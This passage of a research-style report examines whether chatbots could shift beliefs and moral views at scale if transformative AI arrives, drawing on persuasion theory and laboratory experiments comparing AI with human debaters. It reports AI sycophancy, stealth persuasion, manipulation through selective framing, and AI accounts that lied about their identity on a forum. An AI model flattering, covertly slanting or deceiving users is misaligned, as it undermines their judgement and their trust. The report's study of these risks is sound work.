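# Could chatbot influence on beliefs and moral views become a serious concern if transformative AI arrives?

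## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A chatbot is an AI system, built on a large language model, that people use through conversation. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to produce text. Its developer then trains it further, in a stage called post-training, which shapes how it answers questions and gives advice. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, in November 2022. People have since asked chatbots about work problems, symptoms and politics, and researchers have begun to measure whether the answers change what people believe.

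Suppose that a chatbot with several hundred million users leans slightly one way on a moral issue, such as how much adult children owe their ageing parents. A woman asks whether she should turn down a job abroad because her mother is frail. The chatbot gives both sides but spends slightly longer on the reasons for going. Nobody at the company chose this lean, which came from the training text or from post-training, and no single answer would strike a reader as slanted. Over the next few years, the developer replaces the model several times. Each successor is far more capable, knows more, remembers the user for longer, and gives advice that people have good reason to take. Does the lean have little effect, or does it shift views on family duty across whole countries, and could anyone tell which had happened?

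### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

In this report, influence means any change in a person's beliefs, values or actions that using a chatbot causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion is deliberate influence through reasons and information that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgement, for example by deception or pressure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in much the same way, and notes that people often conflate the two.

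The case of the woman with the frail mother shows where that line gets hard to draw. If the chatbot openly argues for taking the job, it is using overt persuasion, and she can argue back. If someone has set it up to favour the job, and it works the reasons into ordinary advice without disclosing that aim, it is using stealth persuasion. She can still inspect each reason, but not how the reasons were selected. If the selection leaves her with a false picture of her choice, this becomes manipulation, even if every sentence was true.

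In the original example, the chatbot influences people without anyone having arranged it, so a rule against deliberate persuasion would not cover it. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can also influence people without anyone intending it. A sycophantic model would encourage a woman who already wanted to go and reassure another who already wanted to stay.

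Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within a few years. It is defined by its effects rather than by a test score, and readers who doubt that it is close can still ask how much chatbot influence would matter if it arrived. The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Industrialisation took generations, which gave schools, churches, unions and parliaments time to respond, though they often did so badly at first.

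### How researchers express the size of an effect

Suppose five people rate the statement "adult children should put a parent's care before their own career" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They answer 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, an average of 50. After talking with a chatbot, each answers five points lower, so the average falls to 45. Researchers would report this as a shift of five percentage points.

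They also use percentage points for the share of people who hold a view, and the two uses can give very different numbers. If anyone at 50 or above counts as agreeing, three of the five people agreed before the conversation (60%) and two agreed afterwards (40%). The same small shift moved the share by 20 percentage points because one person started at exactly 50. If the cutoff had been 80, nobody would have crossed it and the share would not have changed.

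The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. To calculate it, we take each answer's distance from the average, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. For these five people it is about 14 points, so a five-point shift is 5 ÷ 14, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. In a more divided group, with answers of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the standard deviation is about 28 points, so the same five-point shift is about 0.18 standard deviations.

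Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had people rate immoral acts on a 9-point scale, where one step is equivalent to 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But some studies divide by the variation in people's *changes* instead of the variation in their answers, which can make the same shift look much larger. In the example, everyone moved by exactly five points, so the changes did not vary and this method would give an infinite effect. Real experiments also need a control group, who have no conversation or a neutral one, because answers drift between questionnaires on their own.

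### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Several hundred million users is now a low estimate for the largest chatbot service. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company. ChatGPT had 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance, had more than 150 million weekly users.

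The most detailed figures on what people use chatbots for come from the Pew Research Center in the United States. Pew found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, as TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported in June. Fewer people use them for subjects closer to politics. About one American in seven gets news from chatbots, according to Pew findings relayed by the Russian state news agency in RIA Novosti's *Опрос* (2026). *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that in October only 8% of adults, or roughly 20 million people, were using them for information about the 2026 elections. Most of them had asked about candidates or issues, and fact-checking was another common purpose, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026),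 a local news report on the same survey of 5,273 adults. Fact-checking is important because it involves asking the chatbot to settle which of two other sources to believe.

Counting chatbot users misses people who read AI-written text without seeking it out. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults come across AI search summaries at least sometimes. Evidence about chatbot conversations may not apply to search summaries, or vice versa, but a slant in the underlying model could reach people through both.

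Personal advice is harder to count. Teng and colleagues describe a move from mainly work-related use towards advice on health and money, emotional support and everyday decisions. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) also describes growing use for personal health questions. Moral questions are even harder to count, because people seldom call them that. The woman with the job offer would probably tell a pollster that she had asked for career advice. A low count of "moral questions" in a survey would therefore be a poor measure of how often chatbots give answers with moral content.

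Americans do all this without much confidence in the technology. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes run into information they think is inaccurate. Only 16% of adults expect AI to benefit society, according to Pew figures reported by TechSpot, and *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to expect it to be bad for society and for themselves. This low trust might protect people from influence, or it might be an opinion about the industry that they set aside when a chatbot's answer looks sensible. Experiments can distinguish between these possibilities in a way that polls cannot.

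### The pace of AI progress

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by measuring models' time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On the original version of METR's chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026); at that rate it would grow eightfold in a year. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),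 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that capabilities are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The trend looks more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. There are also signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A separate METR assessment of the developer Anthropic estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Time horizons appear much shorter in everyday work. *The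 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate.

Nearly all of this concerns software and research tasks, many with answers that a computer can check. A time horizon does not measure skill at changing minds, and models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. The pace of progress is a reason to take seriously the "far more capable successors" of the opening example, but it does not establish how much more persuasive they would be.

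### Five quantities that decide whether influence matters

Five things determine whether the lean in the example would matter to a society: how many people encounter it, how much each encounter changes them, how long the change lasts, whether people move in the same direction, and whether the society can notice and correct it. The first four multiply. Let *e* be the share of adults who encounter the lean, *d* the average size of the change in those people, and *r* the fraction of the change that survives to the date of interest. Let *c* be the agreement in direction, which is 0 when equal numbers move each way by the same amount and 1 when everyone moves together. The average shift across the population is then

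*e* × *d* × *r* × *c*

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all adults encounter the lean, it moves them by four points, a quarter of the change is left after a year, and everyone moves the same way. The result is 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 × 1, or half a point on a 100-point scale. If 60% of those people moved one way and 40% the other, *c* would drop to 0.2 and the shift to a tenth of a point. One small factor makes the whole product small, so a large *d* alone doesn't establish a large overall shift. Moderate increases in several factors can also produce a much larger shift. If exposure, effect and durability each doubled, the half point would become four points.

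The formula is crude. It treats a year of use as one encounter and assumes that heavy users are as easy to influence as light users, though they may be easier or harder. It also tracks only the average. Sycophancy could push people on opposite sides further apart without changing the average, and that might matter a good deal to a society.

Chatbots may differ most from older kinds of influence in the direction of their effects. Rival campaigns and newspapers push against each other, so much of their effect cancels out. A correlated shift is a change in the same direction across many people because they use the same model, and it is not offset unless other models lean the other way.

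The fifth quantity, correction, works over time and does not fit into the product. A society that notices a shift in its views can argue about it, switch models or demand changes from the developer. It may also decide that the new view is better. If it notices too late, it may face value lock-in, a state in which reflection can no longer easily change its values.

No single kind of evidence covers all five. Theoretical arguments can identify mechanisms and possible limits, but they don't measure the size of effects. Laboratory experiments measure *d* well because researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or a control group, and they can measure *r* if researchers question the same people again weeks later. They provide almost no evidence about *e*, since researchers pay participants for their attention, and Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them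 once you have it. Field experiments and election studies let people ignore the chatbot, so they come closer to measuring *e* and *d* together. The effects have so far been much smaller than those in the laboratory.

Records of real conversations show what people ask and which way the answers lean, so they provide evidence about *e* and a first indication of *c*. They cannot show what a user would have believed without the chatbot. Developers and governments also assess the risk, sometimes with access to unreleased models or internal data, but their assessments are judgements about evidence and cannot replace measurements.

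Effects on a whole population are the hardest to measure. Views on family duty, for example, change for many reasons, and once most people use the same few models, hardly anyone is left to compare them with. Researchers would need records of opinion from before the models spread, or places where the models arrived late.

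## Theoretical arguments about how persuasive AI could become

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, speculated that "persuasion tools" might become powerful well before AI matched people in general ability. These tools included chatbots, news feeds, software that works out which message suits which audience, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise one party on what to say next. He expected feedback to improve them. A system that talks with millions of people can try a tactic on thousands of similar people and keep whatever succeeds, whereas a propagandist in the 1930s found out slowly, if at all, whether a poster had worked. Kokotajlo thought progress would be gradual and that defences would improve too, so public reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing. He still thought this decline mattered, because it would come just when societies had to make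 difficult decisions about AI.

Researchers can test the claim about feedback by training a model on the results of persuasive conversations and checking whether it becomes more persuasive. The balance between persuasion and defence is harder to test because nobody has a good measure of it, and Kokotajlo could not say which side had gained over time.

A year later, Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) drew on ideas from Carl Shulman to build an argument whose steps people could examine one at a time. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). His one-sentence post neither defined superhuman persuasion nor gave a reason to expect it first. The order matters because people may have years to adapt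 if they meet very persuasive systems while AI is still limited in other ways. If superhuman persuasion comes later, it will arrive along with many other new abilities, and people whose judgement it affects will be deciding what to do about all of them.

### Barnes's argument from interaction time

Barnes starts by agreeing with sceptics that short exchanges with people we have no reason to trust rarely change what we do about anything important. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects at most. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The propaganda studies she found reported shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share, though the people studied often saw only minutes of propaganda a week. She also argues that our ancestors lived among people who would have gained by manipulating them, so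 natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate us.

Her second step is that friends and partners probably influence us much more than canvassers do, because we trust them, they know us and, above all, they have time for us. No campaign can supply that much time. Half an hour of individual conversation a day for 100 million people would take 50 million hours, or more than six million people working eight-hour shifts. AI removes this limit. If people spend a lot of time with AI companions, assistants, tutors or therapists, those systems could have a large effect on opinion even if they were no more skilled at persuasion than an ordinary charismatic person. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) make a similar prediction about human-like AI that forms continuing relationships with its users.

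Barnes describes three levels of ability and estimates the probability that each would be technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

| Level | What would happen with about half of the people who tried it | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | They know that the AI may lie and fabricate evidence, talk with it for as long as they like, and then trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
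| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, in whatever direction its controller chooses | 30% |
| Assistant | It proves reliable on matters they can check, so they prefer its advice to their friends' on matters they cannot check, and they let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", but they show that she thought unlikely something that Altman expected, though they defined it differently. She points out that even a few days of trust is enough if people come back before it wears off. The assistant doesn't need charm to earn that trust. Suppose that it has filled in the woman's tax return correctly and found her mother a good physiotherapist. She now has sound reasons to trust it, and she may extend that trust to the question of whether to go abroad,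 where she can't check the answer.

Barnes also explains why developers might build such systems unintentionally. A company can easily ask people whether an answer satisfied or convinced them, but finding out whether it was right may take an expert. She calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid participants, each followed by a question about their opinions. Answers given straight after a conversation are poor predictors of what people will believe or do in a year, so training on these answers might produce a model that is good only at winning brief agreement. In her central scenario for the following five years, assistants trained on user feedback learn to give people compelling arguments for what they already think and weak ones for the other side. This sycophancy would entrench existing opinions more than it changed them.

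Political scientists had tested her first step many times before she wrote. Researchers can use surveys and usage records to check whether people spend long hours with chatbots. The comparison with a spouse is the weak point. People tend to choose partners who resemble them, so we can't tell from a couple's agreement how far either has changed the other, and Barnes concedes that good data are hard to get. Researchers could in principle test the effect directly by randomly assigning people to assistants that lean in different directions and following them for months or years, but such a study would be expensive and hard to get past an ethics committee.

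Barnes thought her argument would apply only if AI progress was fairly slow, because these products would take several years to spread. That qualification matters less now because, judging by how many people use chatbots, much of that spread has already happened. A sudden improvement in the models would reach people who are already in the habit of asking a chatbot for advice.

### Linch's tiers, and where current systems stand

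Predictions about "superhuman" persuasion are unclear without a scale of human ability. Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, proposed a rough scale in two articles in late 2026. The lowest tier is the median person. The second is the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating. The third is peak human ability, and Linch's examples include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. On this scale, superhuman persuasion means being meaningfully better than that peak in several important respects. It does not require hypnosis or words that nobody could resist.

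Linch uses "persuasion" to cover deception, building relationships, starting movements, directing attention, and changing what people think others believe, as well as changing minds by argument. The term therefore includes what this report calls manipulation. A system could be excellent at one of these skills and poor at the rest.

This breadth explains much of where Linch places current systems. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...* (Linch, 2026) put them overall between the median person and the median professional. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) later placed them between professional and peak human in the laboratory, and between median and professional in the real world. The laboratory placement rests mainly on text conversations, in which *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems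 changed more minds than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The real-world placement rests on how few effects Linch sees outside the laboratory. Linch argues that if AI were as good as a professional at most of the work, people in sales, marketing and politics should have taken it up as eagerly as software engineers have, but they seem to use it about as much as other office workers do.

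There is some evidence that experiments understate how persuasive models can be. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and raters placed them at about the 78th percentile of human entries. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the forum itself using the same model, the accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. But the first test used paid raters, while the second counted changed minds. The Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. The gap may therefore be due to lying as much as to skill that the first test missed. Linch argues that the lying makes the second test more realistic, since anyone using AI for harmful persuasion would presumably lie too.

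Linch gives more weight to the lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. That lack is a reasonable guide to how much AI persuasion is happening, but a weaker guide to how persuasive AI can be, because even a skilled persuader has no effect without an audience. Tadepalli suggests that the experiments and real-world evidence differ because people in experiments have volunteered their attention, while a canvasser or an anonymous account has to win it first. If so, both kinds of evidence could be right, and the gap between them could shrink quickly wherever people already give a chatbot their attention.

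In the December article, Linch argues that AI persuasion is reasonably likely to pass the human peak in the near future. Linch wrote most of it before METR published its assessment that progress at Anthropic had sped up. In a note, Linch explains that this assessment and other forecasts of superhuman AI arriving soon made it seem somewhat less likely that anyone would develop or deploy superhuman persuasion before AI research was fully automated. Linch gives no new reason to think persuasion is harder, so the revision seems to come from expecting automated research sooner. It moves away from Altman's order of events and could raise or lower the overall risk, because there would be less time for a persuasive but otherwise limited AI to do damage, but also less time to learn from a milder version of the problem.

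More contests against human experts can test where AI ranks in laboratory settings, and industry surveys can count how many salespeople and campaigners use it. There is no test for the top of the scale, because nobody knows how to run a controlled comparison of founding a religion. The people Linch names as peak performers also succeeded in particular places and times, so it is hard to separate their skill from their luck.

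### Binder's lower bound from honest persuasion

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) starts from deals that benefit both parties, whereas most of these arguments treat persuasion as something one party does to another. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to show them truthfully that it is in their interest. An AI could be far better than any person at finding actions that help the user and also help the AI or its deployer, and it could then persuade people with true evidence alone. Deception could only add to this ability, so honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be. Binder expects that bound to be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent systems.

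Any two parties can make only a limited number of good deals with each other. A persuader who knows what many people want can go further by arranging deals among them and taking a share of the benefit, as a market maker does between buyers and sellers of stock. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson as Democratic leader in the US Senate. The post had little formal power, and its two previous holders had both lost their Senate seats. The Senate had 203 committee seats, distributed largely by seniority, and many senators had ones they did not particularly want. Johnson talked them into exchanges that left them better off and in his debt. He did the same with votes, campaign money and local projects. He became very powerful even though many of the senators disliked and distrusted him.

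An AI could search for possible deals on a far larger scale than Lyndon Johnson could in the Senate. The Senate had 96 members when he became leader, or 4,560 possible pairs. A million users would make about 500 billion pairs, before counting any deal that needs three people. Each person might gain from accepting the AI's offer and still prefer that the AI did not become so powerful. But anyone who refuses gives up their whole gain and barely slows the AI down.

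This argument is persuasive as a bound on getting people to *act*, provided that enough good deals remain for someone to find. The Senate had plenty because seniority had matched people to seats so badly. The argument's implications for beliefs and moral views are much less clear, since the senators who swapped committees did not have to change their minds about anything. A deal might still affect values indirectly, as in the case of the woman with the frail mother. Suppose the chatbot finds a neighbour who wants paid work and could look after her mother. The woman then takes the job abroad without the chatbot saying anything about what children owe their parents. If a million families make similar arrangements, the custom will have changed, and people's opinions about what children owe their parents may change as a result.

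Trust may also link deals to beliefs. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about systems whose goals conflict with ours, argues that it will be in people's interest to believe what a very capable AI tells them, and that they will have difficulty noticing the few places where its advice is wrong. A good record on everything else would be enough for the AI to persuade them, without deception or unusual eloquence.

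Experimenters can already test whether an AI finds better bargains than a human mediator and whether people accept them. They could also have an AI give some participants useful practical help for weeks, then check whether those participants defer more to it on a moral question. But they cannot test by experiment whether a small lead in deal-making would grow into a dominant position across an economy.

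### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The main opposing argument comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. Had our ancestors believed whatever others told them, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them, and evolution would have favoured people who ignored speech. People listen far more than other apes do, so they must be reasonably good at checking what they hear. Mercier calls this ability open vigilance. It lets us learn a great deal from others because we keep track of who deserves trust and whether a claim makes sense.

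An obvious objection is that vigilance evolved in small groups and may fail in a modern environment, as our appetite does when tasty food is cheap. Mercier accepts the comparison but thinks our appetite copes fairly well given the temptation. He estimates that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. He also thinks that people today more often reject true information than accept false information. For example, people who refuse vaccines have usually heard the correct account and did not believe it.

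We can't rerun human evolution to check the premise about our ancestors, but the theory also makes predictions about people today. One is that good arguments should work, and Mercier reports that they do. People who feel sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle change their minds quite easily once someone shows them why it is wrong. Another is that people should resist bad arguments for false claims. The evidence fits this prediction less well, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. *Book Review*, a piece on the blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are discriminating but questions whether this makes deception either rare or unsuccessful. People can be hard to fool in general and still fall for a good deception.

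Mercier's own account of persuasion does not rule out persuasive chatbots. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* quotes a passage from his book that lists what persuasion takes: "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". This list is a good reason to doubt that a stranger's bot will talk many people out of their politics, but it also comes close to describing Barnes's assistant after two years of good service. Barnes and Mercier agree about short exchanges with strangers. They would disagree about whether a chatbot can earn the trust that people give to a knowledgeable friend, and whether it would deserve that trust.

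Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that chatbots may get this trust without earning it. Mercier gives the example of gazelles that jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. The jump shows the dogs that a gazelle is fit, because a weak one cannot do it. Among people, fluent and careful explanation is a similar signal, since it usually takes knowledge and effort. So is patient attention to someone else's problem. A language model can easily produce both, whether or not the content is right, and it has no visible stake in the outcome. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals". They are real features of the system, but they don't carry the information they would in a person. Being vigilant means looking for reasons to doubt, and people tend to accept what they hear when they find none.

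Maynard says nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, and he expects it to fail when users have been warned about the AI, know that a decision is important, know the subject well, compare sources, or have seen the system make mistakes. A job offer abroad is an important decision, so the woman might be on her guard when discussing it, but she would be less so in the many small exchanges before it. Researchers could test the hypothesis by adding hesitations and hedges to a chatbot's answers and measuring whether people believe them less, or by comparing how often people notice flattery from a chatbot and from a person. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to catch its errors, though he acknowledges that the same experience might improve their judgement.

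Vigilance is partly learned, so people may become warier of chatbots, as they became warier of advertising over the twentieth century. Rapid progress in AI would make this harder. A user who has learned to spot one model's weaknesses may find that its successor has different ones, or shows the same ones less often, which gives users less practice at noticing them.

### Attention

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he did not think we should worry about language models, though he said he knew little about them. His main reason was that people's attention is limited. The internet already holds more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so another thousand would change nothing. Hiring someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, but getting people to read it costs more. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested an AI that wrote better than any human advocate, Mercier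 replied that most people still would not be paying attention, and that honest journalists could use the same tool to make accurate stories more interesting.

Simon adds that shifting someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention. The limit on attention seems real for campaigns, advertisers and foreign propagandists, but it applies much less to a chatbot that people open themselves to ask a question. The woman in the example is already reading every word because she wants the answer. Her attention is on her own problem, though, and if the chatbot began lecturing her on family duty, she would probably get annoyed or close the window. In ordinary use, then, a chatbot's influence is limited by how far it can slant an answer before the answer stops being useful to the person who asked. Researchers can measure that limit by varying the slant and recording when users notice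 or leave. They cannot yet say whether a more capable model could slant its answers further without users minding.

### Ceilings, and McKenna's middle position

There may be a limit to how far anyone can change another person's views, even with that person's full attention and complete trust. Suppose the best possible argument would shift someone by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If a skilled human can already manage 8, a perfect persuader adds only 2, however intelligent it is. If the limit is 40 points, AI could become far more persuasive than people. Evolution gives some reason to expect a low limit, because people have practised persuading and resisting one another for as long as they have talked. There should therefore be fewer easy gains than in tasks that natural selection never shaped us for. Experiments on successive models can show whether the gains are levelling off, but a plateau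 might only reflect how far a ten-minute conversation can change someone's views.

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna takes a position between two views of AI persuasion. McKenna attributes the first to Luciano Floridi, who warned in 2024 of "hyper-persuasion", in which AI becomes significantly more persuasive than humans and causes serious political and social problems. The second is that AI will add little to existing techniques of mass persuasion. McKenna thinks Floridi is too alarmist, partly because, as Mercier argues, there may be limits on how persuadable people are. But McKenna thinks there is cause for concern even if AI never argues better than a person does.

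That concern is about how many arguments AI can produce and who controls them. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one thinks of them all on their own. We depend on a "marketplace of arguments", supplied by friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks, and we hope that it gives us a fair sample. Producing arguments used to take time and labour, but an AI system can produce any number of them for whichever conclusion its owner prefers, much as the sophists of ancient Greece reputedly argued any case for a fee. If only a few actors have the money and technology to do this at scale, they could come to dominate the supply. A person who weighed every argument fairly would then still end up with a skewed view, because the sample was skewed. McKenna therefore allows that people who change their minds after talking with a chatbot may be responding rationally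 to the reasons in front of them.

The studies that McKenna relies on tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period, and found them roughly as persuasive as humans. Newer models have been more persuasive than humans in laboratory studies. This weakens the case against Floridi, though outperforming a human debater is still far from "hyper-persuasion", and it does not affect McKenna's own worry. Researchers could try to estimate how much of the argument in circulation comes from a few companies' models. That estimate would not settle whether the sample of arguments is fair, and McKenna concedes that people's answers will depend on which side they think has the better case.

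### Rival AIs that argue back

Competition between chatbots might protect people when their own vigilance fails. If one chatbot favours going abroad and another favours staying, a person who consults both hears the case for each. Binder considers a stronger version, in which each person has a "guardian angel" AI that examines other systems' offers and negotiates for them. Barnes suggests building systems that can tell manipulative content from useful information, so that people can filter what they read.

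Competition between AI models protects people only if the models differ. Models trained on much the same text may share the same biases even if rival companies make them, and then asking a second model only makes the first seem right. The protection also requires people to hear more than one side. If they choose the assistant that agrees with them, competition gives each camp an assistant that defends its existing views. Kokotajlo thought it possible but unlikely that truth would win if every side had powerful tools for making its case. His reason was that two decades of the internet had not obviously had that effect.

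Binder doubts that the contest would stay even, because a smarter AI would find better deals, earn money and influence from them, and use both to get further ahead. Rapid progress makes this more plausible, since a lead of a few months could mean a large difference in ability. Experimenters can have two chatbots argue opposite sides in front of the same person, measure how much of the shift in that person's views survives, and check whether the side with the better evidence tends to win. They can also match a strong model against a weaker one. But they cannot yet test a model much more capable than today's, which is the case that matters most if AI improves as fast as Linch now expects.

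## Laboratory experiments on how far chatbots shift opinions and actions

Most experiments on AI persuasion use the same basic design. Researchers recruit paid participants through a website such as Prolific and ask them to rate their agreement with a statement. A computer then randomly assigns each person to talk with a chatbot that either argues for the statement or, in the control group, discusses something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone then rates the statement again. These count as laboratory experiments because the researchers control the conditions, although the participants are usually at home.

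Suppose average agreement rises from 45 to 58 after the persuasive conversation and from 45 to 46 after the neutral one. The effect is 12 points, because people who heard no argument moved by one point anyway. Random assignment means the two groups differ only by chance beforehand, so with enough people the researchers can be confident that the argument caused the difference.

### Contests with human experts

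*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, admit more immigrants or legalise assisted suicide. The typed conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by giving information, because earlier research had found this worked best.

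The first experiment had three groups of human persuaders. One group was ordinary Prolific workers, and another was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a three-week tournament to change strangers' minds. The last group was 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for, so they could pick the ones that suited them. The second experiment brought back 43 of the debaters for coaching. The third experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

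| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 extra per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about eight paid hours of research, similar prizes and bonuses | 8.3 | 4.6 |
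| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The two figures in each row add up to about 13 or 14 points, which is the AI's own effect. The AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over ordinary people, which was 3.6 points. To check whether any individual matched the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater after coaching, which was still below the AI's average. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader, but without that adjustment, no more people appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance.

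Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. As with the five people in the opening section, a modest average shift can move many people across the midpoint.

The AI beat world-class debaters by four or five points, so the ceiling on persuasion is at least somewhat above the best human performance in typed conversation. It could be just above the AI's 13 points or far above it.

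The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, read the instructions the researchers had given it, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This led them to write 19% more words per message and make 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

Making the AI's replies slower and shorter made much more difference. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. In the second, the researchers made some of the AI models write about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds. Their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, those that made more claims had larger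 effects, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups.

This result makes it less likely that the AI has a special way of bypassing people's judgement, since it did no better than a good debater when it could write no more than the debater. But facts alone may not explain the unrestricted AI's advantage, because the limits changed both the length and speed of its messages, and participants who talked with the slower AI also felt less understood.

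The AI's advantage may also depend on typing. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and most people speak several times faster. In a spoken conversation, the AI also could not deliver 294 words at once, because the listener would have to hear them one at a time. A debater might do much better against an AI on the telephone than in a chat window. The experiments with canvassers raise a similar doubt, since canvassers normally work face to face. The typed result is still more relevant to this report, because most people use chatbots by typing.

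### Voters in three countries

People with no firm opinion about the pension age may still have a very firm one about a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran these experiments in the United States before the presidential election of 2024, and in Canada and Poland before the national elections of 2025. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

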